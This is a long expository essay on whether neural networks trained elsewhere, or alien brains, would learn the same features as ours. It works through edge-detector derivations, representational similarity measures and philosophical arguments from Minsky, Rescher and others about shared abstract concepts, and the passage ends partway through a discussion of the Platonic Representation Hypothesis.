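# Would an alien network learn the same features? Contingent and fundamental concepts in learned representations

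## The question about aliens and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, until the network produces the right outputs. When a network learns to name the objects in photographs, nobody specifies which features it should detect. Researchers have nevertheless found neurons in such networks that respond to edges or curves, and others that respond to wheels, faces or dogs. Some of these detectors also appear in networks with different designs. It is an open question how many of them every learner would acquire, because some may result from the objects found on Earth, the tasks that people set, or the way present-day networks learn.

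In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, the host Rob Wiblin asked whether a model trained by aliens, or an alien brain, would show the same common features. Olah had led the OpenAI team that studies the insides of networks and had recently left to help start another AI company, Anthropic. Wiblin suggested that other planets will have lines too, but that some higher-level features may correspond to things that exist only in our world. Olah agreed, but called the idea "purely supposition" and "really tempting to imagine". He explained that the work feels more compelling to him if it uncovers something deeply fundamental than if it describes the accidents of a single system. This is a reason for some caution, since the idea's proponents would like it to be true.

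Just before this, Wiblin had raised the more ordinary possibility that networks learn the same features because people show them all the same cats, dogs and landscapes. Olah replied that networks trained on places rather than objects develop many of the same early features but rather different late ones. This weakens Wiblin's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people took both sets of photographs with cameras on Earth.

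The exchange builds on a claim from the year before. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three "speculative" claims about neural networks, the last of which is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.) They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's last claim turned out badly wrong, and they accepted that theirs might too. Their evidence, which they called "anecdotal", was that a couple of low-level features appeared in several well-known network designs. These were curve detectors and the less expected high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture borders on a smooth area. The evidence did not cover detectors for wheels, faces or dogs, and Olah and colleagues left open whether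 most features recur across models. They wrote that researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features if universality holds in its strongest form, but would have to study each important model separately if it mostly fails.

The low-level part of the claim has since held up in a very different design. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them, whereas the networks in *Zoom In* slide small filters across the image. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), human annotators labelled about 6,600 features from three such transformers. These included edges and curves. In one network's second layer, each curve detector responded most strongly to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered all angles, as they do in the older designs. The pictures used with both kinds of network came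 from people.

### From an edge to a car

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. A simple example is an edge between light and dark, which one neuron can detect in a patch of six pixels. The patch has two side-by-side columns of three pixels, and each pixel is a number for its brightness. The neuron multiplies the left-hand pixels by +1 and the right-hand pixels by −1, adds everything up, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If the patch is an even grey, the columns cancel and the output is 0. If the left column is bright, with three 9s, and the right column is dark, with three 2s, the output is 27 − 6 = 21.

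Neurons in later layers take the outputs of earlier detectors as their inputs. Olah and colleagues traced how this produces curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A curve detector's strong positive weights lie along an arc. At each point on the arc, the neuron is excited by short lines or simpler curves that run along the tangent and inhibited by ones that run the opposite way. Curves then combine into circles, and wheel detectors appear in later layers. A car detector in a still later layer responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and car windows at the top.

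In this chain, the account of the curve detectors is better tested than the account of the car neuron. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights for a curve detector by hand, and their artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) objects that explaining the car neuron through wheels, windows and car bodies leaves out all the other connections that lead into it, and that it is unclear how much of the neuron's behaviour remains without them.

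A network computes low-level features, such as edges, curves and colour contrasts, from a small patch of the input. A high-level feature depends on many lower-level ones and stands for something like an object, a scene or a plan. A concept is a high-level feature that a system can reuse across situations and tasks, whether or not people have a word for it. For example, CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match images with captions, has a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. The word "concept" is contentious, and Olah told 80,000 Hours that he felt nervous about describing such neurons as being about concepts, even though much of that description would be true.

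Not every feature has its own neuron. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The feature is then a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, can recover some of these features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that the tool found additional curve detectors that fill gaps left by the single neurons. Anyone who searched an alien network one neuron at a time could therefore miss a feature that is there and conclude that the network lacks it.

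### What an alien learner could have different

The alien in Wiblin's question might differ from a human-built network in its world, its senses, its task or its learning machinery.

For a network, the world is the training distribution, meaning the examples from which it learns, so a network trained on a planet without dogs would see no pictures of dogs. The senses determine what part of that world reaches the learner. A camera records a dog as a grid of red, green and blue values, while sonar or smell would produce quite different data from the same dog. Even small changes to the input can affect the learned features. Engineers often shift the colours of training images at random so that the network relies on colour less, and according to Olah, one can often tell from pictures of the learned features how much the colours were shifted.

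A network's task determines which distinctions are useful for it to learn. InceptionV1 has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog, and it devotes many neurons to them. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and about 5% of its last layer concerns geography, which Olah said he would never have predicted. However, CLIP was also trained on different images from InceptionV1, so the differences in what they learned can't be attributed to the task alone.

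Learning machinery covers the architecture of the learner and the procedure that trains it. The vision transformers contain a feature that clearly reflects this machinery. It detects L-shaped corners that are well aligned with the grid of patches, but does not respond when the same corner falls across several patches. This limit comes from the grid rather than from anything about corners. The same networks also contain features for particular rows, columns or positions in the image, which depend on the position codes that engineers attach to the patches.

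A feature is fundamental for a stated class of learners if every learner in the class acquires it. It is contingent if its presence or form depends on a particular world, set of senses, task or machinery. Both terms are meaningful only once someone specifies which of these four may vary.

Whether a feature is fundamental or contingent depends on which learners are being compared. If they differ only in their machinery, and all name dog breeds from the same photographs taken with the same camera, then any learner that does the task well must somehow tell dogs from other things. Within this class, a dog feature is as good as fundamental. If the class also includes learners from planets without dogs, the same feature becomes contingent, even though the detector has not changed. The same is true of edges. A learner whose only sense is smell receives no image and has no edges to detect, so "edges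 are fundamental" may be true of all learners with camera-like eyes but is false of learners in general.

Admitting more learners to a class can therefore shorten its list of fundamental features but never lengthen it. One competent learner that manages without a feature removes it from the list, whereas agreement among any number of networks only makes its place there more plausible. The class must also include a standard of performance, because otherwise a network that has learned nothing would refute every claim that a feature is fundamental. Wiblin's question covers two classes, models trained by aliens and alien brains. A model trained by aliens might run on machinery much like ours and differ only in its data and task, whereas an alien brain could differ in all four respects.

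### Same features, same neighbours, readable features

The claim that an alien network has learned "the same features" as ours could mean that both networks compute and use the same property, that both treat the same inputs as alike, or that a feature of one network can be read out of the other. People often conflate these claims, although one can be true when another is false. Earlier research had found strongly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues pointed out that such neurons do not necessarily represent the same feature. A detector for fur texture would also correlate with a detector for dog bodies, though the two features are importantly different.

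An invented example with five images illustrates the difference numerically. Network A has one neuron for fur and one for wheels. In network B, the first neuron responds to dog bodies and the second has no simple meaning. Each pair of numbers gives the two neurons' activations for an image, and an image's nearest neighbour is the one whose pair is closest in straight-line distance.

| Image | Network A | Nearest in A | Network B | Nearest in B |
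|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | (8, 0) | Fur coat | (8, 6) | Hairless dog |
| Hairless dog | (2, 0) | Spaniel | (7, 3) | Spaniel |
| Fur coat | (9, 0) | Spaniel | (1, 0) | Bicycle |
| Car | (0, 7) | Bicycle | (2, 4) | Bicycle |
| Bicycle | (0, 8) | Car | (2, 3) | Car |

Representational similarity is the extent to which two systems agree on which inputs are alike. One way to measure it is to count the rows in which the neighbour is the same for both networks. Three rows match here (the hairless dog, the car and the bicycle), so the score is three out of five. This method doesn't require matching individual neurons, so it also works for systems that are built quite differently.

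Whether three out of five is a lot depends on the null baseline, the score that unrelated systems would reach. Each image has four possible neighbours, so random choices would agree in 1.25 rows on average, and in three or more rows about one time in ten. Five images are therefore too few to rule out chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that in real networks, greater depth or width alone can also raise similarity scores. After correction for this effect, agreement on near neighbours remained across different kinds of data, but the convergence that global measures had seemed to show largely disappeared.

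A linear probe tests whether a property can be read out of a network's activations. It is a simple model with one weight per neuron and a threshold, and researchers train it on labelled examples to predict the property. A probe for wheels in network B could give the first neuron the weight −1 and the second +1. The weighted sums, in the order of the table, are then −2, −4, −1, +2 and +1. They are positive only for the car and the bicycle, although no threshold on either neuron alone would separate these two from the rest.

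The method that reads network A's wheel feature out of network B fails for its fur feature. In network B, the activations of the two furry images, the spaniel and the coat, add up to (9, 6), and so do those of two furless images, the hairless dog and the bicycle. A probe therefore gives both pairs the same total whatever its weights, so it cannot put both furry images above a threshold and both furless ones below it.

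A probe can fit almost any labels when there are enough neurons and few images, so researchers have to test it on images it was not trained on. A probe that passes this test shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Olah and colleagues gave further evidence for curve detectors. Images optimised to excite these neurons turn into curves, and drawn curves excite them while straight lines do not. The neurons' incoming weights amount to a method for finding curves, and circle detectors in later layers use their output. A claim that two networks share a feature needs roughly this evidence from both networks.

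Shared neighbours are much easier to obtain, but they establish less. Networks A and B agree on three images out of five, yet only one of them has a fur detector. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges criteria of agreement from weaker to stronger in a lattice. It places neighbour overlap near the bottom, well below the common representation that others have inferred from it. We therefore cannot answer Wiblin's question about whether the aliens' network would contain the same features by counting shared neighbours.

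## Why edge detectors appear, and what they depend on

Edge detectors are the strongest candidates for features that an alien network would also learn. They appear in image networks with quite different designs, and cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, respond to edges in much the same way. But these networks and brains all process scenes from the same planet, so their agreement cannot show that edges are fundamental. Deriving edge detectors from stated premises can show more, because each premise is a condition that an alien's world, senses, task or machinery might not meet.

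### Pairs of pixels give waves

The simplest regularities in a set of images concern pairs of pixels. The covariance of two pixels is positive if they tend to be brighter than average together, and negative if one tends to be bright when the other is dark. A pixel's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how much its brightness varies across the images. These are called second-order statistics because each comes from multiplying two brightness values.

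Principal component analysis is a standard method that uses only second-order statistics. It first finds the set of pixel weights whose weighted sum varies most from image to image. Each later set gives the weighted sum that varies most while staying uncorrelated with the earlier sums. These sets of weights are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the table of covariances for all pairs of pixels. Multiplying the matrix by an eigenvector scales the eigenvector by a constant, its eigenvalue.

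Suppose that image statistics are the same at every position. This is roughly true of photographs, since people point cameras in all sorts of directions. The covariance of two pixels then depends only on how they lie relative to each other. A ring of four pixels is enough to see what follows. Pixel 4 sits next to pixel 1, so no pixel has a special place. Let each pixel have variance 4, neighbours covariance 2 and opposite pixels covariance 1:

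| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Pixel 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Pixel 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Multiplying each row by the weights (1, 0, −1, 0) and adding up gives 4 − 1 = 3 for the top row and 0, −3 and 0 for the others. The result, (3, 0, −3, 0), is three times the original weights, so they are an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The weights (0, 1, 0, −1) are another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The remaining eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.

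All four are samples of a smooth wave (a sinusoid) that completes zero, one or two cycles around the ring. The weights (1, 1, −1, −1) also qualify and look a little like an edge, but they are the one-cycle wave shifted by half a pixel, and they cover the whole ring. A local edge detector with the weights (1, −1, 0, 0) fails the test because the matrix turns it into (2, −2, −1, 1), which is not a multiple of the original weights.

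Changing the three covariances would change the eigenvalues but not the waves. A larger image has more waves, running in many directions, but each still fills the image. Principal component analysis would therefore find the same kind of feature in any world whose statistics do not vary with position.

Results from photographs support this. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) computed the principal components of small patches of natural scenes and found that they were not local. Components that looked identical came from artificial noise with the same mixture of wave strengths as natural images but with the waves shifted at random, so the components hold no information about the objects in the scenes.

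### Sparse codes and independent causes

Olshausen and Field's own method describes an image patch I as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ. It chooses patterns and coefficients to minimise

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term measures how well the code preserves the image by adding up the squared differences between the actual and reconstructed brightness at every pixel (x, y). The second term penalizes the use of coefficients. S is a function such as |x| or log(1 + x²), which gives a few large coefficients a smaller penalty than many small ones whose squares have the same total. σ sets the scale of the coefficients, and λ sets the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy. For each patch, the method first finds the best coefficients for the current patterns. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the sum of the two terms, averaged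 over many patches.

Two invented worlds on the ring of four pixels illustrate what the charge adds. Pixel values in both are measured from average brightness. In a world of sparks, every image has one pixel at 2 or −2 and the other three at 0. In a world of waves, every image is (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1) or (1, −1, 1, −1), or the negative of one of these. If all images in a world are equally common, each pixel has variance 1 and no two pixels are correlated. The two worlds therefore have the same covariance matrix, and principal component analysis cannot distinguish them.

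A sparse code can. The spark (2, 0, 0, 0) is half the sum of the four waves, so a code made of waves needs four coefficients of ½ to represent it, while a code made of sparks needs one coefficient of 1. Both codes reconstruct the image perfectly, and in each the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. But with S(x) = |x| and both constants set to 1, the sparsity penalty is 2 for the wave code and 1 for the spark code. In the world of waves, these penalties are reversed.

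Olshausen and Field ran a larger test of this kind. Their method learned single pixels from artificial images composed of single pixels, and gratings from images composed of gratings, so edges are not built into it. They then trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the patterns were local, oriented and specific to one scale. This made them much like the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex, which are the patterns of input to which those cells respond. Olshausen and Field considered this unsurprising, since natural images contain local, oriented structures.

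Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, arrived at edges through a different requirement, statistical independence. Independent component analysis treats each image x as a mixture of unknown causes, x = As, where s lists the strengths of the causes and the columns of the matrix A are the patterns they contribute. The method looks for filters W whose outputs, u = Wx, are independent, so that knowing one output gives no information about the others. Independence is a stronger condition than lack of correlation. If one output is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, the two are uncorrelated, yet the first determines the second.

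Many sets of filters produce uncorrelated outputs. Principal component analysis gives one set, the waves, and requiring the matrix of filters to be symmetrical gives another. On the ring above, pixel 1's filter in the symmetrical solution has the weights (0.62, −0.17, 0.04, −0.17), a positive centre with a mostly negative surround. Second-order statistics can therefore yield local filters if something in the learner favours them. Bell and Sejnowski obtained waves from photographs of trees and leaves with principal component analysis, and small centre-surround spots with the symmetrical solution. When they required the outputs to be independent, not just uncorrelated, the 144 filters were local and mostly oriented.

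If the images were Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of pixels followed a bell curve, requiring the filter outputs to be independent would add nothing to requiring them to be uncorrelated. Covariances completely determine such a distribution, so uncorrelated outputs would already be independent. The oriented filters must therefore come from some non-Gaussian property of the scenes.

Bell and Sejnowski identify this property through phase, the position of a wave's crests. A sharp step from light to dark consists of many waves of different frequencies that line up at the step. Covariances record how strong each wave is but not where its crests lie, so they don't capture the alignment. A photograph is still recognisable after its wave strengths are evened out, but looks like noise without its phase information.

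A single filter that fits the step in one place can replace many waves. Its output is large where a boundary passes and close to zero on smooth surfaces, so the distribution of its outputs has a sharp peak and long tails. Kurtosis measures how strongly a distribution has this shape, and is 0 for a bell curve. The average kurtosis was 10.0 for Bell and Sejnowski's independent filters, 4.5 for the spots and 3.7 for the waves. The filters are oriented because boundaries are usually long. A contour running through a patch makes all the spot-shaped filters along it respond together, so their outputs are neither sparse nor independent. An elongated filter covers the same stretch with a single output.

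The two methods overlap a good deal, so they are not fully separate confirmations. Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm assumes that the causes have peaked, long-tailed distributions, and Bell and Sejnowski suggest that both methods arrive at edges because both produce very sparse outputs. Details of the filters also depend on how the photographs are prepared. Bell and Sejnowski's filters were mostly very fine, unlike the range of sizes in the cortex, but on Olshausen's preprocessed images their method gave patterns of several sizes, similar to his.

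### Sharp boundaries in trained networks

Image classifiers learn edge detectors even though their training neither penalises them for using many neurons nor rewards independence between neurons. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) used synthetic images to find which property of the data is responsible. They generated random 28 × 28 pixel images with the same statistics at every position, then pushed the pixel values towards two extremes, which gave the images sharp edges. They trained a network to distinguish images with fine structure from images with coarse structure. Each of its 100 hidden neurons received input from every pixel, so the design did not favour local features.

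The network got more than 98% of the images right. About half of its neurons ended up with large weights only in a small region, and the other half learned combinations of waves. Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian images with exactly the same covariances, which look blurry. This time all the neurons learned waves, and accuracy was only slightly lower. The task, the network and the second-order statistics were the same, so the sharp edges must account for the local features. The experiment is weaker evidence about orientation, because Ingrosso and Goldt measured how concentrated the weights were, not whether they picked out a direction.

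More recent work narrows down the kind of non-Gaussian image that is needed. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) derives equations for the early training of a single neuron on a similar task. Two terms determine how each weight changes. One depends only on covariances and limits the overall size of the weights. The other drives growth and depends on how strongly the weight's pixel correlates with the neuron's total input. For Gaussian pixels, the growth term is exactly proportional to this correlation, so it is four times as large for a pixel with a correlation of 0.8 as for one with 0.2. For pixels that are either black or white, the ratio is about 5.1. The weights on the most strongly correlated pixels then outgrow the rest, and the neuron's weights become concentrated in one part of the image.

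The same equations predict that local fields will not form on elliptical data, even when the data are far from Gaussian, and Lufkin and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with many neurons. One example of elliptical data is a set of blurry Gaussian images whose overall contrast changes at random from one image to the next. Extreme values are common in these images, but there are no sharp boundaries. Non-Gaussian data are therefore not enough to produce local features. The equations rest on simplifying assumptions and strictly hold only until the weights start to concentrate, though solving them numerically gives a peak in nearly the same place as actual training.

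### What symmetry guarantees

One can also derive features without image statistics. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, start from groups of transformations. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of the four-pixel ring. A network is invariant to a group if applying any of the group's transformations to the input leaves the output unchanged. Marchetti and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the weights of each neuron in an invariant network match a harmonic of the group, up to a linear transformation. Harmonics are the components into which the group's Fourier transform splits a signal.

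For the ring, these components are again the waves. The harmonics are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, i, −1, −i), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −i, −1, i), where i is the square root of −1. The harmonic (1, i, −1, −i) combines the two one-cycle waves from the covariance example into one list of complex numbers.

Requiring a neuron's output to stay the same when the image is rotated favors Fourier features over edge detectors. For example, suppose a neuron has the weights (1, i, −1, −i) and outputs the squared size of its weighted sum. For the image (5, 2, 0, 1), the sum is 5 + i and the output is 25 + 1 = 26. If we rotate the image by one pixel to (1, 5, 2, 0), the sum becomes −1 + 5i and the output is still 26. An edge detector with the weights (1, −1, 0, 0) isn't invariant, because its output changes from 3² = 9 to (−4)² = 16.

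The theorem has several assumptions:

- The group is finite, and the network is invariant to all of it.
- The weights are complex numbers, whereas most networks use real ones.
- No neuron's weights are all zero. (For groups in which the order of transformations matters, the condition is somewhat stronger.)
- The model has "unitary symmetries". This means that if two sets of weights of equal size compute the same function, they can differ only by a rotation of each neuron's weights in the complex plane, or its equivalent in higher dimensions.
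- For the neurons to form the complete Fourier transform, their weights must also be orthogonal, which means that no neuron duplicates part of another's pattern.

Some polynomial models and many single neurons have unitary symmetries. For ordinary deep networks, Marchetti and colleagues could show this only for the first layer and under further conditions. They leave open whether the theory covers attention, which transformers use to pass information between parts of the input.

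The harmonics are fundamental for models that meet the assumptions, regardless of their training data or how they were trained. In one experiment, the training signals were random noise, and how the group's transformations combine could still be worked out from the weights. But this holds only if the network is invariant, and the theorem does not show that training will make it invariant or that an alien's task would require invariance. The theorem also does not guarantee edge detectors. Marchetti and colleagues state that their theory does not extend to local versions of the harmonics, such as Gabor filters, the small fading patches of wave that are a common model of edge detectors.

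A different symmetry argument does lead to local features. *Covariance properties under natural image transformations for the generalized Gaussian derivative model* (2023) builds on a theory by Lindeberg that derives the shapes of first-layer receptive fields from axioms about the symmetries of the environment, without any training. According to the paper, these shapes describe cells in the retina and the primary visual cortex well. This argument, too, applies only to environments with those symmetries.

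### A narrow layer delays edges

Even in our own world, a learner can lack edge detectors where one would expect them. In mammals, cells at the output of the retina respond to a spot of light with a dark surround, or the reverse, and sharply oriented cells appear only in the cortex. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, asked whether the optic nerve could be the reason, as it has room for relatively few fibres. They trained networks to classify small greyscale photographs of ten kinds of object. Two layers stood for the retina and the later ones for the brain, and they varied the number of channels at the retina's output. (A channel is one detector repeated across the image.)

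When Lindsey and colleagues gave the second layer of their network 32 channels, most of its detectors were oriented. With four, two or one, the second layer had centre-surround detectors, and mostly oriented ones appeared in the third layer, where the network widened again. With two narrow layers in a row, both developed centre-surround detectors, and the oriented ones appeared one layer later. Centre-surround detectors still appeared when every neuron could learn its own weights, which kept the number of neurons small but removed the limit on the number of types. The cause was therefore the small number of neurons rather than the small number of types. A plausible reason is that a single vertical edge detector would lose most horizontal contours, while a centre-surround detector passes on contours in all directions.

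These networks thus still learned edge detectors, but later. When no convolutional layer followed the narrow one, the network never widened in the same way, and the shapes of its detectors varied between training runs and were hard to interpret.

A network's depth also affects its earliest features. Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, followed up this part of Lindsey and colleagues' work with networks of two to five layers, trained on colour versions of the same kind of photographs. First-layer features in the two-layer networks responded strongly to fewer images than those in the deeper networks and were more tied to particular classes. Slapik contrasts a feature resembling a red square on blue, which responds more to aeroplanes than to birds, with one resembling a green line above a pink one, which responds to both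 about equally. A shallow network has few later steps in which to combine lines into objects, so its first layer has to separate the classes more directly. These networks were very small, with six first-layer filters and at most about 60% accuracy on new images, and the difference in class preference between two and three layers was not statistically significant. How far the effect carries over to large models is uncertain.

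### The premises of the edge result

The derivations and experiments together suggest six premises. For each of them, one can describe a world or a learner in which it fails.

| Premise | Where it fails | What the learner would have instead |
|---|---|---|
| The sense delivers an image in which nearby values are related | A creature that only smells | No edges, as there is no image |
| Similar structure occurs at every position | An eye that is fixed on one horizon | Detectors for that horizon, and different ones elsewhere |
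| Scenes have sharp boundaries | Dense fog, or a sense that blurs everything | Waves, as with the Gaussian images of Ingrosso and Goldt |
| Boundaries are long and run in many directions | Points of light in the dark, or nothing but vertical stripes | Dots, as with the single-pixel images of Olshausen and Field, or vertical edges only |
| The task or the training method makes boundaries worth detecting | A device that reports average brightness, or one that uses only covariances | Equal weights on all pixels, or waves |
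| The layer has enough neurons | A narrow early layer | Centre-surround detectors, with edges a layer later, as Lindsey and colleagues found |

The evidence for these premises is uneven. Researchers have varied sharpness and layer width while holding everything else constant, but the fixed eye and the creature that only smells are thought experiments. Evidence of intermediate strength comes from milder changes to the visual world, such as rearing kittens among stripes or training networks on images of cells or satellite photographs.

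The claim that any learner reasoning about images needs edges is false as stated. Ingrosso and Goldt's network did well on blurry images without any local features, let alone edges. Even where all six premises hold, "needs" is too strong. A learner without edge detectors loses no information, since the 64 waves of an 8 × 8 patch can reconstruct every possible patch exactly, and so can the 64 raw pixels. However, it has to use many numbers where one would do.

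A learner will probably develop edge detectors if it receives images of a world with long, sharp boundaries, has enough neurons, and benefits from describing those images efficiently or from telling them apart by their boundaries. No theorem yet covers this whole case. The requirement for boundaries may be easy to meet, because opaque objects produce them wherever there is light to see by. Wiblin remarked that other planets will have lines too. This argument supports his remark better than the agreement among networks on Earth does, although it applies only to aliens that see.

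## Arguments that different learners must, or need not, share abstract concepts

The derivation for edges starts from the statistics of neighbouring pixels. Nobody has a comparable derivation for wheels, numbers or causes, and no one can yet write down the corresponding statistics for the situations in which a learner would need the concept of a cause. The arguments about abstract concepts are therefore more general, and come from the debate about whether people could talk to extraterrestrials, from statistics and from the philosophy of induction.

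### Minsky's and Rescher's aliens

Edward Regis's 1985 collection *Extraterrestrials* included essays by Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) argued that people and cooperative aliens could converse because they would think in similar ways. His first premise, economics, is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs some concept of a thing to manage what fills space and some concept of a goal to manage its time. His second premise, sparseness, is that simple, useful ideas are rare and that no similar ideas are equally simple and useful. Any search that begins with simple ideas will therefore find the same few.

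Minsky supported the economics premise with a calculation. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a learner that stored whole scenes would never meet the same one twice and could not learn from experience. It has to group features into objects. This is a good argument for some grouping, but not for ours in particular. Minsky also advised dividing a situation into parts within which the effects of an action stay local. That narrows the choice, but it also makes the parts depend on what the learner can do, and a beetle and an elephant can do very different things to a tree.

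The evidence for sparseness came from an experiment on Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the first few thousand of them, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string by one symbol again and again. Minsky regarded this as the seed of arithmetic, and concluded that an evolving mind would find counting long before it found anything similar to counting.

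He added that arithmetic is hard to change slightly. Anyone who leaves out the number 4 still has to say what 2 + 2 is. If the answer is 5, then 5 must be even, and once the rest of arithmetic is adjusted to fit, only the names of the numbers have changed. Making 139 equal to 145 also makes 6 equal to 0 and 4 + 5 equal to 3, and such numbers are useless for keeping track of things.

Another of Minsky's examples supports his view that simple structures are isolated, but it also shows that an isolated structure may have more than one natural description. As a schoolboy, he looked for an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus. He concluded that none exists, although he noted that the complex numbers have "essentially four signs". Three signs are possible in the same sense that the complex numbers have four. The signs are three directions at 120 degrees to one another, numbered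 0, 1 and 2, and equal steps in all three cancel out. Multiplying two steps means multiplying their lengths and adding their direction numbers, with 3 counting as 0 and 4 as 1. The resulting system obeys the ordinary laws of algebra and is again the complex numbers. Two learners could thus arrive at the same mathematical structure with different basic concepts, one using three signs and the other four.

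Minsky called his arguments "very weak", and he worked out only the case of arithmetic. He suspected that the same holds for objects, causes and goals. He also accepted that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple, since standing on two feet feels easy but requires complicated machinery. He granted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things allow many variations. His conclusion may hold only for beings that still care about survival and control of the physical world.

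In *Extraterrestrial Science*, Rescher argues that science depends on the physical, biological and social constitution of the inquirers as well as on nature. Their needs shape the questions they ask about nature, and their senses limit the answers they can receive. Since aliens would have different needs and senses, they might develop a science that we could not understand. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), Rescher accepts that such a science would deal with the same world as ours, but expects its formulation, subject matter and concepts to differ. He therefore rejects the argument that aliens must arrive at the same science as us because they study the same world.

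The historian of ideas David Dunér extends this view to basic mathematics, Minsky's best case. In *Cognitive Foundations of Interstellar Communication* (2011), Dunér argues that such mathematics rests on a human way of experiencing the world as separate objects in three-dimensional space. An alien that experienced true continua might find the real numbers more natural than 1, 2 and 3. Dunér adds that all human cultures have language, but only a few developed advanced mathematics on their own. That is evidence against advanced mathematics being inevitable, but counting is much simpler. Minsky's machines count by repeating a step, with no objects around them, and a creature in a featureless ocean could do the same.

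Differences in the senses might matter more for physics. Keaton (2017), in *Science is indeed special*, imagines a dark planet with microscopic inhabitants who can see single photons and feel single atoms. Everything they observe happens in jumps, so they do not think of time as continuous. Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, raises the possibility that aliens could develop technology without understanding the theory behind it. This matters for Minsky's argument because he took intelligence to be the ability to solve hard problems, such as building spaceships. His remark that speed distinguishes intelligence is a partial answer. Evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people took only hundreds of person-years. Trial and error without theory may also produce a spaceship, but probably slowly.

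Rescher's premise that inquiry is an interaction is hard to deny, but it leaves open how much the results depend on the inquirer. People can't sense radio waves, but they discovered them using instruments that turn them into something people can see or hear. Inquirers who start with different senses may therefore end up studying many of the same things, though they may still describe them differently. For example, most mechanics textbooks treat mass, length and time as basic, but the philosopher Norman Swartz notes in *Beyond Experience* (2001) that some nineteenth-century physicists defined mass through length and time alone. In their system, a body's mass is the acceleration it causes at some distance, multiplied by the square of that distance. At the Earth's surface, about 6.37 million metres from the centre, things fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. The Earth's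 mass is then about 4 × 10¹⁴, measured in cubic metres per second squared instead of kilograms.

Swartz also mentions the two versions of quantum mechanics from the 1920s, Schrödinger's, which used waves, and Heisenberg's, which used matrices. He suggests that a civilisation with only one of these kinds of mathematics would not recognise the other as mathematics. However, Schrödinger argued in 1926 that the two theories are equivalent, and a constant converts one measure of mass into the other. These cases resemble the three and four signs, because a translation exists even though each side computes with concepts the other doesn't use. They are good evidence that a successful science need not use our concepts, but poor evidence for Rescher's stronger claim that we could not gain access to an alien one.

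### Many tasks, more capacity and simplicity

Minsky's two premises reappear in more recent work on neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim that different networks are coming to represent the world in the same way. They give three reasons to expect convergence: models learn more tasks, have more capacity, and favour simple solutions. Gröger and colleagues' correction for network size has cast some doubt on whether measurements support the claim.

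They argue that the more tasks a learner has to do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Suppose there are four kinds of berry: red and round, red and long, green and round, and green and long. There are 15 ways to sort the four kinds into groups. If only the red berries are edible and a learner has to predict which ones are, it can't group a red kind with a green kind, which leaves four ways. If it also has to predict which berries will roll, it must separate round from long as well, which leaves only one way, with each kind in its own group.

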